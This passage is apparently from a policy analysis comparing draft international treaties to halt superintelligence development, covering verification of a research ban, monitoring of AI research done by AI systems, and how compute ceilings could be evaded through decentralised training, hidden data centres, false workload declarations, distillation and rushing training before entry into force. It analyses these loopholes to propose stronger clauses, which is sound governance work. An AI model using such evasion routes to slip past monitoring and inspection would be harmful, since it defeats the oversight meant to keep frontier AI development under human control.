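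The agreement suggests three methods for international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, while the researcher's own government watches for misconduct. Officials could also track where these people work and place permanent auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. *Article IX* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would have the treaty's own agency conduct the interviews and audits, and would track researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs.

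The drafters think this is feasible because few people have the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues give these estimates:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

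The figure of 5,000 is rough. The drafters added up the published contributors to six models, for a total of 2,708, and allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail. The first row rests partly on an Amazon research chief's remark that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget.

A few thousand people may be too few to watch, depending on who makes the discoveries. People outside the top companies can also afford eight H100s, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. States could interview that many people, but it would be much harder to confirm that none of them was lying, and a government running a secret project would help its researchers lie.

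In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the methods as "a kitchen sink approach". The 2026 paper extends the list to 28 methods, including search warrants, sting operations and automated code review. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects, and undeclared data centres the hardest problem.

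Scher argues that monitoring large clusters would partly address small hidden ones. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheater with a small cluster would eventually need a large one to test them. Most large clusters would be monitored, and the whitelist check there would expose a new method. This would not catch a state that had also hidden a large data centre.

The law would also deter people even without inspections. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level once the work was a crime, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold improvement would take between ten and a hundred years instead of one. But progress may slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could include very capable people in secret government projects, whom the law would not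 deter.

### Research by AI systems

Article VIII applies to research by any entity within a state's jurisdiction, so a company could not avoid the ban by having its AI systems do the work. Article IX would be much less useful against research done by AI, because AI systems have no employment to track. Inspectors would instead have to find out what the systems were working on. In the 2025 talk, Scher called this a much harder problem and gave it as a reason to sign a treaty soon.

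Three approaches are available, each with a serious weakness:

- Software could scan the requests and answers of every model for signs of AI research. Users could disguise the work, and nobody would scan models on undeclared chips.
- Chips could run only approved models. This would require chips that can prove which model they are running, and current hardware does not make that easy.
- States could stop developers from training models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data. Testers cannot yet establish the most that a model is able to do, so they could not confirm that the limit had worked.

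One advantage, according to Scher, is that close surveillance of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. But once models can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a suitable model. In August 2025 the drafters judged that inference with existing models could not substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. METR's 2026 finding that models' research abilities are improving quickly makes that judgement harder to rely on, but Article IX has not changed to reflect it.

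### Scientific freedom

The drafters accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend the ban only as necessary. MIRI wrote in 2026 that limits on large training runs would be "a solid start" by themselves, which suggests that states could adopt the limits first and debate the research ban later. However, the limits would weaken in the meantime.

American law may be a bigger obstacle to these bans than the drafters' brief discussion suggests. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a scheme to classify AI research and stop its publication would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article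 on the hydrogen bomb, but the case ended without a ruling from a higher court after a newspaper published similar material. The government in that case could point to what a hydrogen bomb does, but nobody can yet point to a catastrophe caused by AI, and the paper finds no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

The ban on teaching and publishing is the part of Article VIII most exposed to a lawsuit, because it interferes with speech more directly than a ban on funding or large experiments. The drafters suggest that states could begin with publication and funding, but in the United States only funding looks like an easier place to start. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models has better prospects in court if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review. Article VIII sets no deadline for the Research Controls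 division to answer a researcher and gives the researcher no right to appeal.

In the talk, Scher replied to people who call a research ban crazy that it is "only a little crazy", since governments already restrict weapons research and the export of some technical knowledge. The comparison is weaker for AI because the same improvement can serve both a hospital and a superintelligence project. Scher and colleagues warn in their paper that governments could use these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate science, but they consider it a greater danger to freedom that a race to ASI could leave ten or fewer people in control of the technology. Their draft sets no limit on how long officials may track somebody who once worked on a banned topic.

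## Evasion of the compute limits and the clauses against it

A developer can get around a compute limit by hiding a forbidden training run or by gaining capability in ways the limit does not count. The MIRI agreement has clauses against most methods its drafters foresaw. The 2023 compute-cap draft has few, because Miotti and Wasil left most enforcement to later negotiation.

| Evasion | MIRI agreement | 2023 compute-cap draft |
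|---|---|---|
| Training split across small clusters | Articles II and V forbid it | No clause on splitting, but the ban on the finished model applies |
| Undeclared facilities | Articles V and X forbid them and provide for inspections | States report their own hardware; the inspection protocol is unwritten |
| False declarations of what chips are doing | Article VII provides for checks | Article V calls for checks on how developers use declared hardware; the inspection protocol is unwritten |
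| Work moved to states outside the treaty | Articles I, VI, VIII, X and XII | No clause on non-parties |
| More compute when a model is used | No limit | No limit |

The book draft, like the MIRI agreement, forbids states to break up clusters in order to escape monitoring.

### Training split across small clusters

The MIRI agreement lets people keep small groups of AI chips without supervision, but Article V.2 bars them from combining the chips into a covered cluster, using them for prohibited training, or moving them between sites "to defeat monitoring". Article II also treats distant chips as one cluster if a network lets them work on the same job.

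Suppose a developer has ten sites in ten towns, each with sixteen H100s. None of the sites is a covered cluster if they are kept separate. The drafters estimate that one site would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If all ten trained one model together with perfect efficiency, they would take 73 days. The agreement plainly forbids this, because the linked sites form a single undeclared cluster of 160 H100s and the run exceeds the compute ceiling.

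But an inspector who visited one site would find only sixteen chips, which the owner is allowed to keep. To prove a violation, the inspector would have to learn what the chips were computing and who else was taking part. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, treats a run spread over several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. Inspectors may see every part of such a run without knowing that the parts belong together.

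The wording also leaves two smaller gaps. Article V.3 forbids "Parties", which are states, to break up clusters. If a company divided its chips among ten buildings a month before the agreement took effect, its government would start with ten small holdings that it need not declare. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by then, but this company would have only 160. The rule against moving chips depends on the owner's purpose, so an owner could claim to be moving them for cheaper electricity. If the owner complied, the required 14 days' notice of transfers would at least create a record of each move.

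The 2023 draft has no rule on splitting a training run between sites. It bans AI systems above the ceiling wherever a developer trains them, so the finished model would be illegal. But states must report only "large concentrations" of hardware, so nobody would have to report the ten sites.

### The losses and scale of decentralised training

Training spread across distant sites loses some efficiency because chips in different towns cannot exchange data as fast as chips in one building. Each site therefore trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then average their changes. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 sites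 gives a factor of about six.

The same trend gives a factor of about 1.6 for ten sites. After 73 days, the ten sites would have performed 10²⁴ operations and broken the ceiling, but their model would be only about as good as one trained with 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP in a single building. To match a model trained at the ceiling, they would need about 115 days. Inspectors would therefore gain six weeks, little compared with the two years that the sixteen-chip limit seemed to guarantee.

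Rahman (2026) tested that limit in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from MIRI itself, by simulating training over ordinary internet connections. Rahman concluded that a well-funded developer could exceed the 10²⁴ ceiling using only clusters too small to require registration. In most of the larger simulated runs, the main loss came from averaging many copies of the model, which left between 15 and 90 per cent of the compute effective. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much this way as in one data centre.

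These results come from a simulator that Rahman fitted to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. Rahman warns that the figures become very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The conclusion about the MIRI ceiling is safer, because the largest published real-world run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the ceiling. Rahman and Epoch AI broadly agree on the losses, but both rely on the same 2025 experiments by Zachary Charles and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

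Rahman also explains why a treaty might make slow, secret training more attractive. Today a developer who starts a very long run will lose to one who waits and starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. The longest run worth starting is roughly

*T* = 1 / (*g*<sub>H</sub> + *g*<sub>S</sub> + *g*<sub>I</sub>)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. With recent growth of 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year, *T* is about four and a half months. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumed that the agreement would slow these rates to 6, 50 and 3 per cent, which gives 740 days. By the drafters' own estimate, sixteen H100s need 730 days to reach the ceiling. Under the agreement, then, even a single cluster at the limit could just about finish a forbidden run before it stopped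 being worthwhile. The longer a run lasts, though, the more chances somebody has to report it.

#### How far decentralised projects can grow

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised pre-training runs as of December 2025 had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organisers would have to gather enormous numbers of chips. After comparing today's networks with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, and with the computers that run Bitcoin, it concluded that decentralised runs might grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold.

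That is reassuring about the frontier but not about the MIRI agreement, because the largest of these runs needed less than a doubling to pass the agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. At twentyfold growth a year, that would take about two months. The low end of Epoch AI's range, about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is far above the MIRI ceiling, but only the high end passes Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷. Large companies might also split training between giant sites, as in the 10-gigawatt run across a dozen locations described in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, but inspectors could easily find buildings of that size.

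How well most compute ceilings work therefore depends on how quickly methods for training at small sites improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this improvement as the strongest argument against governing AI through compute, because it could make frontier training runs physically undetectable within a decade.

The MIRI agreement is also hard to apply to decentralised projects that operate openly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes a developer who spreads a run over several clusters from a community that pools its members' computers. INTELLECT-1, a decentralised model with 10 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, so it would have needed approval. Article IV requires inspectors to be "physically present at the training facility", but a community run has no single facility. Read literally, the article would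 either require an American and a Chinese inspector at every contributor's location or prohibit the run. Kryś and colleagues think such projects could protect private data and counter concentrations of power, and prohibiting them would lose those benefits.

#### A limit on memory

Scher and colleagues measure clusters by speed and write that other properties, such as memory, matter less. Rahman disagrees for training that is split between sites, because a site with more memory can hold a larger model, and some chips have far more memory relative to their speed than the H100. Rahman would amend the definition of a covered cluster to include any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s.

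Rahman estimates that the amendment would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model by about half. Evasion would still be possible. The amendment is easy to apply because memory is a published specification, but the paper is inconsistent about the memory threshold. Its discussion of the burden on ordinary users assumes that registration starts at 4,000 gigabytes.

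More sites require more buildings, purchases and technicians, and any of the technicians might reveal what they know. Rahman therefore favours combining several measures, only some of which are in the MIRI agreement.

| Measure | Rahman's rating against private groups | Against states | In the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips with location checks | High | Medium | Register of covered clusters only |
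| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Yes, in Article X |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | No |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Yes, up to 20 a year in each country |

The most serious gap is in the registry, since a registry of covered clusters would not include the ten sites in the example. Location checks would require features that current chips lack. Rahman advises against monitoring internet traffic, which would reveal little, and against slowing everyone's connections.

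Article X protects whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution, cancels any contract that would silence them, and offers them and their families asylum. It does not pay them; Scher and colleagues considered payment but worried that governments would see it as bribing citizens to defect. Rahman points to the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Payment might work well for informants at a company, but an engineer in a secret state project would probably care more about leaving the country safely.

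### Undeclared facilities

A state could cheat on a larger scale by leaving a whole data centre out of its register. The MIRI agreement requires states to declare every covered cluster. Article X also forbids them to interfere with other states' monitoring by satellite and similar means, or to obstruct it through "deliberate concealment measures".

The rule against interference is hard to apply to computers. Article II includes "cyber" capabilities among the means of monitoring, and Article X protects them when a state uses them consistently with international law. If Chinese engineers found and removed American spying software in a data centre, the United States could call that interference, and China would answer that the intrusion was unlawful. International lawyers disagree about when such spying is legal, so both states could be sincere. An annex could settle the matter by listing what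 operators may do to protect their own networks.

A state that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. But each inspection needs the consensus of the council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Removing the inspected state's vote, while keeping the annual limit on inspections to prevent harassment, would make the threat of inspection credible.

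The limit of 20 inspections a year works much better for large sites than for small ones, since inspecting ten sites once each would use up half of it. Rahman adds that inspectors should visit suspected sites at the same time, because some newer training methods continue when individual sites drop out.

An inspection could come too late even if nobody obstructs it. Five thousand H100s at half speed could reach the ceiling in less than two and a half days, and the request, the council's decision and the 24 hours' notice could easily take longer. Daley argues that a system gives no useful warning if it discovers a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model.

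The MIRI agreement also has no specific rule for a model produced by an illegal run. Article IV requires states to stop and report an illegal run if it is still going, and the council may impose further restrictions, again by consensus. No article requires the developer to delete the model. The 2023 draft is stricter, since it prohibits states from allowing anyone to possess, transfer or use a system above the ceiling.

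#### What a hidden site proves

The presumption clause covers AI development that breaks the training limits in Article IV, but not hidden chips. If American intelligence found 5,000 undeclared H100s in a Chinese warehouse and no sign of training, it would have proved a breach of Article V but not an attempt to build superintelligence, which Article XII requires before a state may attack. This limit is sensible, since the chips might belong to a smuggler or be used for weather forecasting. But it would also give the state that hid them time to argue about their purpose.

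Under the 2023 draft, states must submit reports that are meant to help uncover secret facilities. A state that hides a data centre will leave it out of its reports, so this duty works only if outsiders have independent evidence. The draft would also give whistleblowers "appropriate protections" and set up an international hotline.

Neither text specifies how large a secret run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, or with what probability. Daley expects governments to fight over these questions. Opponents of a nuclear test ban, for example, argued that nobody could verify the ban because explosions could be muffled, which was possible but difficult. Such arguments would be easier to judge if a treaty stated its detection standard in advance, though each government would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

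### False declarations about workloads

A developer could also use a declared data centre and lie about what its chips are doing. Article VII of the MIRI agreement requires continuous verification of "total chip usage". Operators might have to declare their workloads, and inspectors might rerun some of them.

A successful rerun shows only that the declared job was real. If an operator declares ten jobs and inspectors reproduce all ten, the chips might still have run an eleventh. To rule that out, inspectors must account for the chips' remaining time, using evidence such as electricity use, network traffic and hardware records. The text lists these methods as options from which the technical body chooses, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

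No article directly obliges operators to describe their workloads truthfully. Article X lists "falsification of declarations" among the matters that whistleblowers may report, so the drafters clearly regard it as a violation. A sentence in Article VII would make that explicit and could distinguish deliberate lies from clerical errors.

The slow cables that the drafters suggest are meant to separate training from ordinary use, which is also getting harder to do. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction because much of its computation goes to generating attempts, which is inference. In INTELLECT-2, a decentralised reinforcement learning run, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, according to Epoch AI. An inspector would therefore need to know what happened to the generated text as well as what the chips were doing.

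A developer can also divide a run among several cloud companies so that each part looks too small to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing under the MIRI agreement, because one division of the technical body collects all declarations and passes them to the United States and China. Article V of the 2023 draft calls for verification that nobody uses declared hardware to exceed the ceiling, but it does not require operators to declare their workloads, so inspectors might not have records of the parts to compare.

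The weakest point is sites that matter to national security, where Article VII.5 allows foreign inspectors less physical access and relies more on automated monitoring. A government could label a site as military to limit inspectors' access. But inspectors with full access might learn how fast a country can mobilise its computers and which sites support its armed forces. Daley argues that better monitoring can make this problem worse, since a state that fears what inspectors might infer will give them less data, and the resulting doubts lead the other side to demand more. Daley proposes that the parties specify, before any inspection, exactly what each monitoring method may reveal, and that the inspected state be allowed to check what inspectors kept.

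AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about declared sites. It argues that, with inspectors working alongside staff, an unapproved run would be about as hard to hide as an aeroplane taking off in view of air-traffic control. That is plausible for a commercial data centre where inspectors have full access, but it does not apply to a military site they see mainly through sensors, or to a site they do not know about.

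### Work moved to non-parties

A treaty cannot normally impose duties on a state that has not joined it, so a developer might move to such a state, or hire staff and rent chips there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up with them in a couple of years.

Under Article VI of the MIRI agreement, the technical body would normally refuse any sale of AI chips, or of the machines that make them, to non-members. Only members would be allowed to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, which the drafters see as a reason to join. Article I commits members to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in other states. MIRI explains in its summary that members need not themselves enforce the ban on non-members.

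Export controls do not affect chips that a non-party already has, but Kryś and colleagues think the controls remain useful even as training becomes less centralised. Non-parties could still rent chips in member states, where the technical body would monitor their use. The drafters would consider banning such rentals if necessary.

The rules on people and money are less complete. Article VIII forbids states from funding, hosting or supervising banned research, which covers a project divided between countries. Article IV, which limits training, has no similar list. Its limits apply to any entity "within its jurisdiction", which clearly includes an American company but may not include that company's subsidiary in a country outside the treaty. If the parent company paid for the subsidiary to do a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using familiar methods, lawyers could argue that the run was neither banned research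 nor training under American jurisdiction. Extending the list in Article VIII to prohibited training would close this gap.

Evidence about non-parties would have to come mainly from intelligence services. Article X encourages members to help each other monitor non-parties but does not require it. If other pressure failed, Article XII would permit an attack on a project aimed at superintelligence in any state. However, it refers to activities "in violation of" the agreement's articles, which do not bind non-parties. The same sentence names non-parties, so the drafters obviously mean to include them. The drafters could avoid this problem by describing the forbidden activities without calling them violations.

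The 2023 draft has no clause on non-parties, although it would take effect after only two states had ratified it. It does not restrict chip exports. Members may not transfer AI systems above the ceiling, and must report suspected work on highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council. Any permanent member of the council could veto action against itself or an ally.

### More compute at use

A developer can stay within every training limit and still get better results by letting a trained model compute for longer. Neither the MIRI agreement nor the 2023 draft caps this computation. Aguirre's outline does, through its limit on running speed, but only at an enormous scale.

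Under the MIRI agreement, the technical body may slow down chips in monitored facilities, but the stated purpose is to distinguish inference from training. The text and commentary also differ on whether the research ban covers inference. Article VIII lists better training methods, and the definition of frontier methods excludes any that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. According to the commentary on Article VIII, however, the ban must also cover improvements in inference. A researcher who found a much better way for an old model to use extra time could cite the list in defense, while an accuser could cite the article's opening sentence, which covers any research that would "materially advance toward ASI".

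Miotti and Wasil's thresholds depend only on the compute required to develop a model. Article III of their draft provides for lowering the thresholds because new prompting techniques can make dangerous AI possible with less compute. Lowering them would affect existing models, because the draft bans the use of any system above the ceiling, whereas lowering the MIRI ceiling would restrict only new training.

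#### Whether training limits still bind

Daley writes that reasoning models can gain new capabilities from extra computation when they are used, without a new training run, so training compute cannot permanently be a proxy for capability. Daley still supports monitoring it for now, because a large training run is visible and gives some warning before the model is finished.

According to Rahman, developers can make up for less training by using more compute per answer. They usually prefer the opposite and train a model for longer than seems efficient, because they pay for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model. A ceiling on training compute would remove that choice and push them toward using more compute for inference.

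This would be expensive for a company with millions of customers, which would pay extra for every answer. A small group that wanted a few very good answers, such as a plan for a weapon or a better training method, would pay very little. Training limits therefore restrict mass services more than they restrict the few users who worry the drafters most.

The strongest reply to the concern that developers could evade training limits by running models for longer is that the extra time helps only a model that has learned to use it. Reasoning models learn this through reinforcement learning, which counts as training, and the MIRI agreement limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP. The agreement's chip limit also applies to running models, so anyone using more than sixteen H100s for this must do so in a monitored facility.

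Sixteen H100s can do a lot of inference, however. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, the chips could in theory produce 80,000 tokens a second, enough for 1,600 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be much lower because memory, not arithmetic, limits text generation. Still, a private group could run many copies of a lawful model for months without telling anybody, and the agreement would forbid this only if it amounted to restricted research or an attempt to build superintelligence.

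Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that their plan "relies too heavily on remaining in the current AI development paradigm", in which better AI needs a great deal of compute, and they cite OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign of change. They kept the design because it lets people continue to use existing AI. They also note that inspectors can check for the training of new models much more easily than for dangerous work by old ones. AI companies already scan customers' requests for signs of weapons research, but Scher and colleagues do not know how complete that monitoring is, and they warn that it could become impossible as models improve.

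The Conditional AI Safety Treaty handles this problem better in principle. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which states would pause AI when safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. The institutes could therefore test a model with as much computing time as a determined user would give it. But the treaty uses a compute threshold to choose which developers to audit. If that threshold counted only training compute, the institutes might never examine a small model that became dangerous when run for long enough.

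## Treatment of models that already exist

When a compute ceiling takes effect, people will already be using many models that exceed it. Developers keep some of these models on their own servers and sell access. They have published the weights (the trained parameters) of others, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's help. A treaty must therefore either outlaw products that people rely on or let them continue under easier terms, which is known as grandfathering.

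### A ban on possession and use

Article II.1 of Miotti and Wasil's 2023 compute-cap draft would require states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft has no exemption for existing models. On a literal reading, a state would have to close every service that runs on GPT-4, which took about 21 times that much compute, and make it illegal to keep a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V3, which is also above the limit. The usual rule that treaties are not retroactive would protect a company from blame for having trained a model before the treaty, but not for still possessing it afterwards.

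The draft takes effect 60 days after the second state ratifies it, and 30 days after ratification for each state that joins later. It has no transition period, so a hospital in one of the first two states could have only two months to replace software built on a banned model.

Outsiders could check whether a company has stopped selling access to a model such as GPT-4, but not whether people have deleted their private copies of a model. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. As an example of how to stop a dangerous model from spreading, Article IV of the draft suggests withdrawing access to its API, the connection through which customers' software sends requests to the developer's servers. That does nothing about copies people have already downloaded. In practice, the ban would remove the commercial products, and the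 remaining copies would belong to people willing to break the law.

An annex naming the prohibited models could at least make the ban more precise. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty named the ships that its parties had to scrap. With a similar list of models, inspectors would not have to estimate the training compute of each one, which outsiders do badly, but the list would not help them find copies of the models.

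### The post-training cap

The MIRI agreement restricts training but generally not the use of finished models. No article expressly permits anyone to run an old model, but doing so is allowed because the agreement does not ban it. The drafters' commentary mentions existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of AI chips. However, Article I would forbid an owner to deploy an old model that turned out to be a superintelligence.

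Owners may do only limited further training on their old models, however. Article II counts "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training, and Article IV prohibits post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP need approval from the American and Chinese inspectors. The book draft has the same cap, and MIRI kept it in its May 2026 summary.

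Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for treating the use of existing models differently from their modification. Many models above the ceiling they set have public weights, and no government can recall every copy, so a ban on using them would fail. Scher and colleagues think a ban on large modifications could work because these take many chips, which governments can monitor.

The second half of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because the agreement's chip limit does much less to enforce the post-training cap than the ceiling. Sixteen unsupervised H100s would need two years to reach the ceiling but only 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP. To make a secret post-training run take two years as well, states would have to monitor any group of chips faster than 1.6 H100s, or about five gaming cards. The cap would work in declared data centres, where inspectors can watch the chips. Elsewhere,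 an inspector who found a modified model could not tell from its parameters how much compute the changes had taken. The cap also applies to each run separately, so an owner could legally make large changes in stages.

The definition has some odd effects on smaller and unfinished models:

- A university with an old model that took 2 × 10²² FLOP could not train it further with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. With the inspectors' approval, it could train a new model from scratch with more compute than that.
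- A company might be halfway through a run of 10²⁷ FLOP when the agreement takes effect. Its government would have to halt the run, but the company would still have the latest checkpoint. If that checkpoint is an AI "created" before the agreement, the company may run it and add up to 10²³ FLOP. The text does not define "created".

### One open-weight model under two drafts

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has public weights, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This exceeds the 2023 ceiling even if inspectors convert all the operations from 8-bit to 32-bit. A translation company that downloaded a similar model before the treaty might want to fine-tune it on a billion tokens of its own translations. If the model has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a week on one H100 at full speed.

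| What the company wants to do | 2023 compute-cap draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the file | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Run the model for its own staff | Forbidden | Allowed, in a declared facility if it uses more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Sell access to customers | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Share or sell the weights | Forbidden | Allowed; no rule on weights |
| Fine-tune with 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed without approval |
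| Fine-tune with 5 × 10²² FLOP | Forbidden | Needs approval |
| Fine-tune with 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Use its answers to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden, because this uses the old model | Needs approval |

The MIRI agreement would allow everything the company is likely to want to do. The cap of 10²³ FLOP is 2 per cent of the compute used to train the original model and more than 150 times what the company needs. The cap would stop some serious attempts to make the model more capable. Epoch AI's upper guess is that the reasoning training behind o1 used a tenth of the pre-training compute. A developer using the same share here would need 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the cap, but one that needed only a fiftieth would be within the cap.

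The last row of the table shows a way around the cap. If a developer distils an old model into a new one, the new model comes under the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit for post-training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list distillation among the loopholes in American and European compute thresholds, along with fine-tuning and model expansion, which means adding parameters to an existing model and then training the result. The MIRI agreement does not specify how much of an old model a new one may contain before it counts as the old one, so an owner could add a few layers and claim the higher limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve such a run, and their refusal would be easier to defend if a clause applied the lower cap to any model built from an older one or trained on its answers.

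A more serious gap in the rules on weights is that no article restricts the sale or publication of models, although the agreement controls exports of AI chips and the machines that make them. The day after it took effect, a company could publish a private model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or sell it to a developer in a state outside the agreement. The drafters suggest that members could, if necessary, stop non-members from using models through APIs, but they do not mention the weights. They tolerate old models because nobody can recall the copies, but that reason does not apply to a model that has never left its developer's servers. A ban on publishing or exporting the weights of any model above the ceiling would take nothing away from ordinary users.

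The drafters seem to regard these models as dangerous when held by a state that leaves the agreement. Under Article XV, a departing state must cooperate until the other parties are sure it cannot deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds". It would therefore have to give up models its citizens had used legally before it left, which in practice means giving up the chips that run them.

### Old models that can do AI research

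Letting people run models that predate the agreement is safe only if running them cannot do much harm. Scher and colleagues judged that existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" to do much harm, but they were assessing the models of August 2025, and the agreement would protect every model that exists when it takes effect. They also write that states would have to control inference once a model could substantially automate AI development.

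By December 2026 the leading models were much stronger, as METR's findings on research abilities and OpenAI's theorem-prover indicate. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be pointless if models contributed little to building their successors. The drafters' judgement is out of date for the newest models, and a treaty signed now could not rely on it, though none of this shows that today's models could create a superintelligence without further training.

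Other articles would limit the harm. If a company's old model discovered a better training method, the research ban and the whitelist would prevent the company from openly using that method on a large scale, but a secret project could still do so.

The agreement also gives inspectors little authority over the old models themselves. Article XIII allows the technical body to test models created through "declared training or post-training". The body therefore cannot test a private model from before the agreement unless someone retrains it, even if it is the most capable model in the country. The commentary on the same article calls for the body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old AI perform much better, which it could hardly do without access.

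Article VII, by contrast, may be too strict. It requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot verify that they are not being used for prohibited training, and MIRI's summary confirms that the rule also covers prohibited research. If a model can do AI research, inspectors could not rule out prohibited research without knowing what the model was writing for its users. Depending on how strict they were, inspectors could therefore shut down almost any data centre that ran a capable old model, or allow them all.

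States could avoid much of this by grandfathering only the models that the drafters assessed, those released by August 2025. Developers could continue to run newer private models under closer supervision, with logs that inspectors could search for signs of AI research. Companies would resist this because customers prefer the newer models. The supervision also could not cover newer models with public weights.

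### The rush to train before the deadline

If a treaty exempts existing models, developers have a reason to train the largest models they can before it takes effect. The MIRI agreement would limit new models to 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute but set no limit for existing ones. If the largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, as the trend suggests, their owners would keep models trained with 5,000 times the compute allowed for any new competitor. That advantage would last as long as the agreement did, and the US and Chinese governments would each want their own companies to have it.

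A rush would not take long. With 100,000 H100s at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a developer could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days, as much as xAI used for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues propose a staged path to an agreement, in which the United States and China notify each other of major training runs before they negotiate limits. That would give developers far longer, and companies would learn at each stage that a ceiling was coming. Each government would also see from the notifications that the other side was rushing, which might encourage it to rush too.

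The MIRI agreement sets no cut-off date earlier than its entry into force. It also has no standstill clause, which would oblige states to stop large training runs while waiting for the agreement to take effect. No article specifies how or when the agreement enters into force, although its definition of an old model depends on that date. The book draft's articles on definitions and training also use the date of entry into force and set no earlier cut-off.

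States that join late would have an even better opportunity to keep using large models. A country could stay outside the treaty for two years, train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and then join. Article IV would limit its later training but would not stop it from running that model. The threat of sanctions or an attack under Article XII might deter the country from training the model, but would not determine what happened to the model once the country joined.

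The 2023 draft has neither a cut-off date nor a standstill clause, but it needs them less because a model above the ceiling would become illegal as soon as the treaty bound the developer's state, even if the developer had rushed to finish it beforehand. The developer would do better to lobby against ratification or move the model to a country that had not joined.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is a partial substitute for a standstill clause. It bars a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it from defeating the treaty's object and purpose. Governments could disagree about whether one large training run does that. The duty also begins only at signature, but most of the rush to train models could happen during the negotiations.

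A cut-off date would be more precise. For example, the parties could ban the use of any model above the ceiling that finished training after the day negotiations opened. Inspectors would then have to establish each model's age, which would already be difficult under the MIRI agreement because it requires a register of chips but not of models. A state that secretly trained a model after the cut-off could claim to have finished it earlier.

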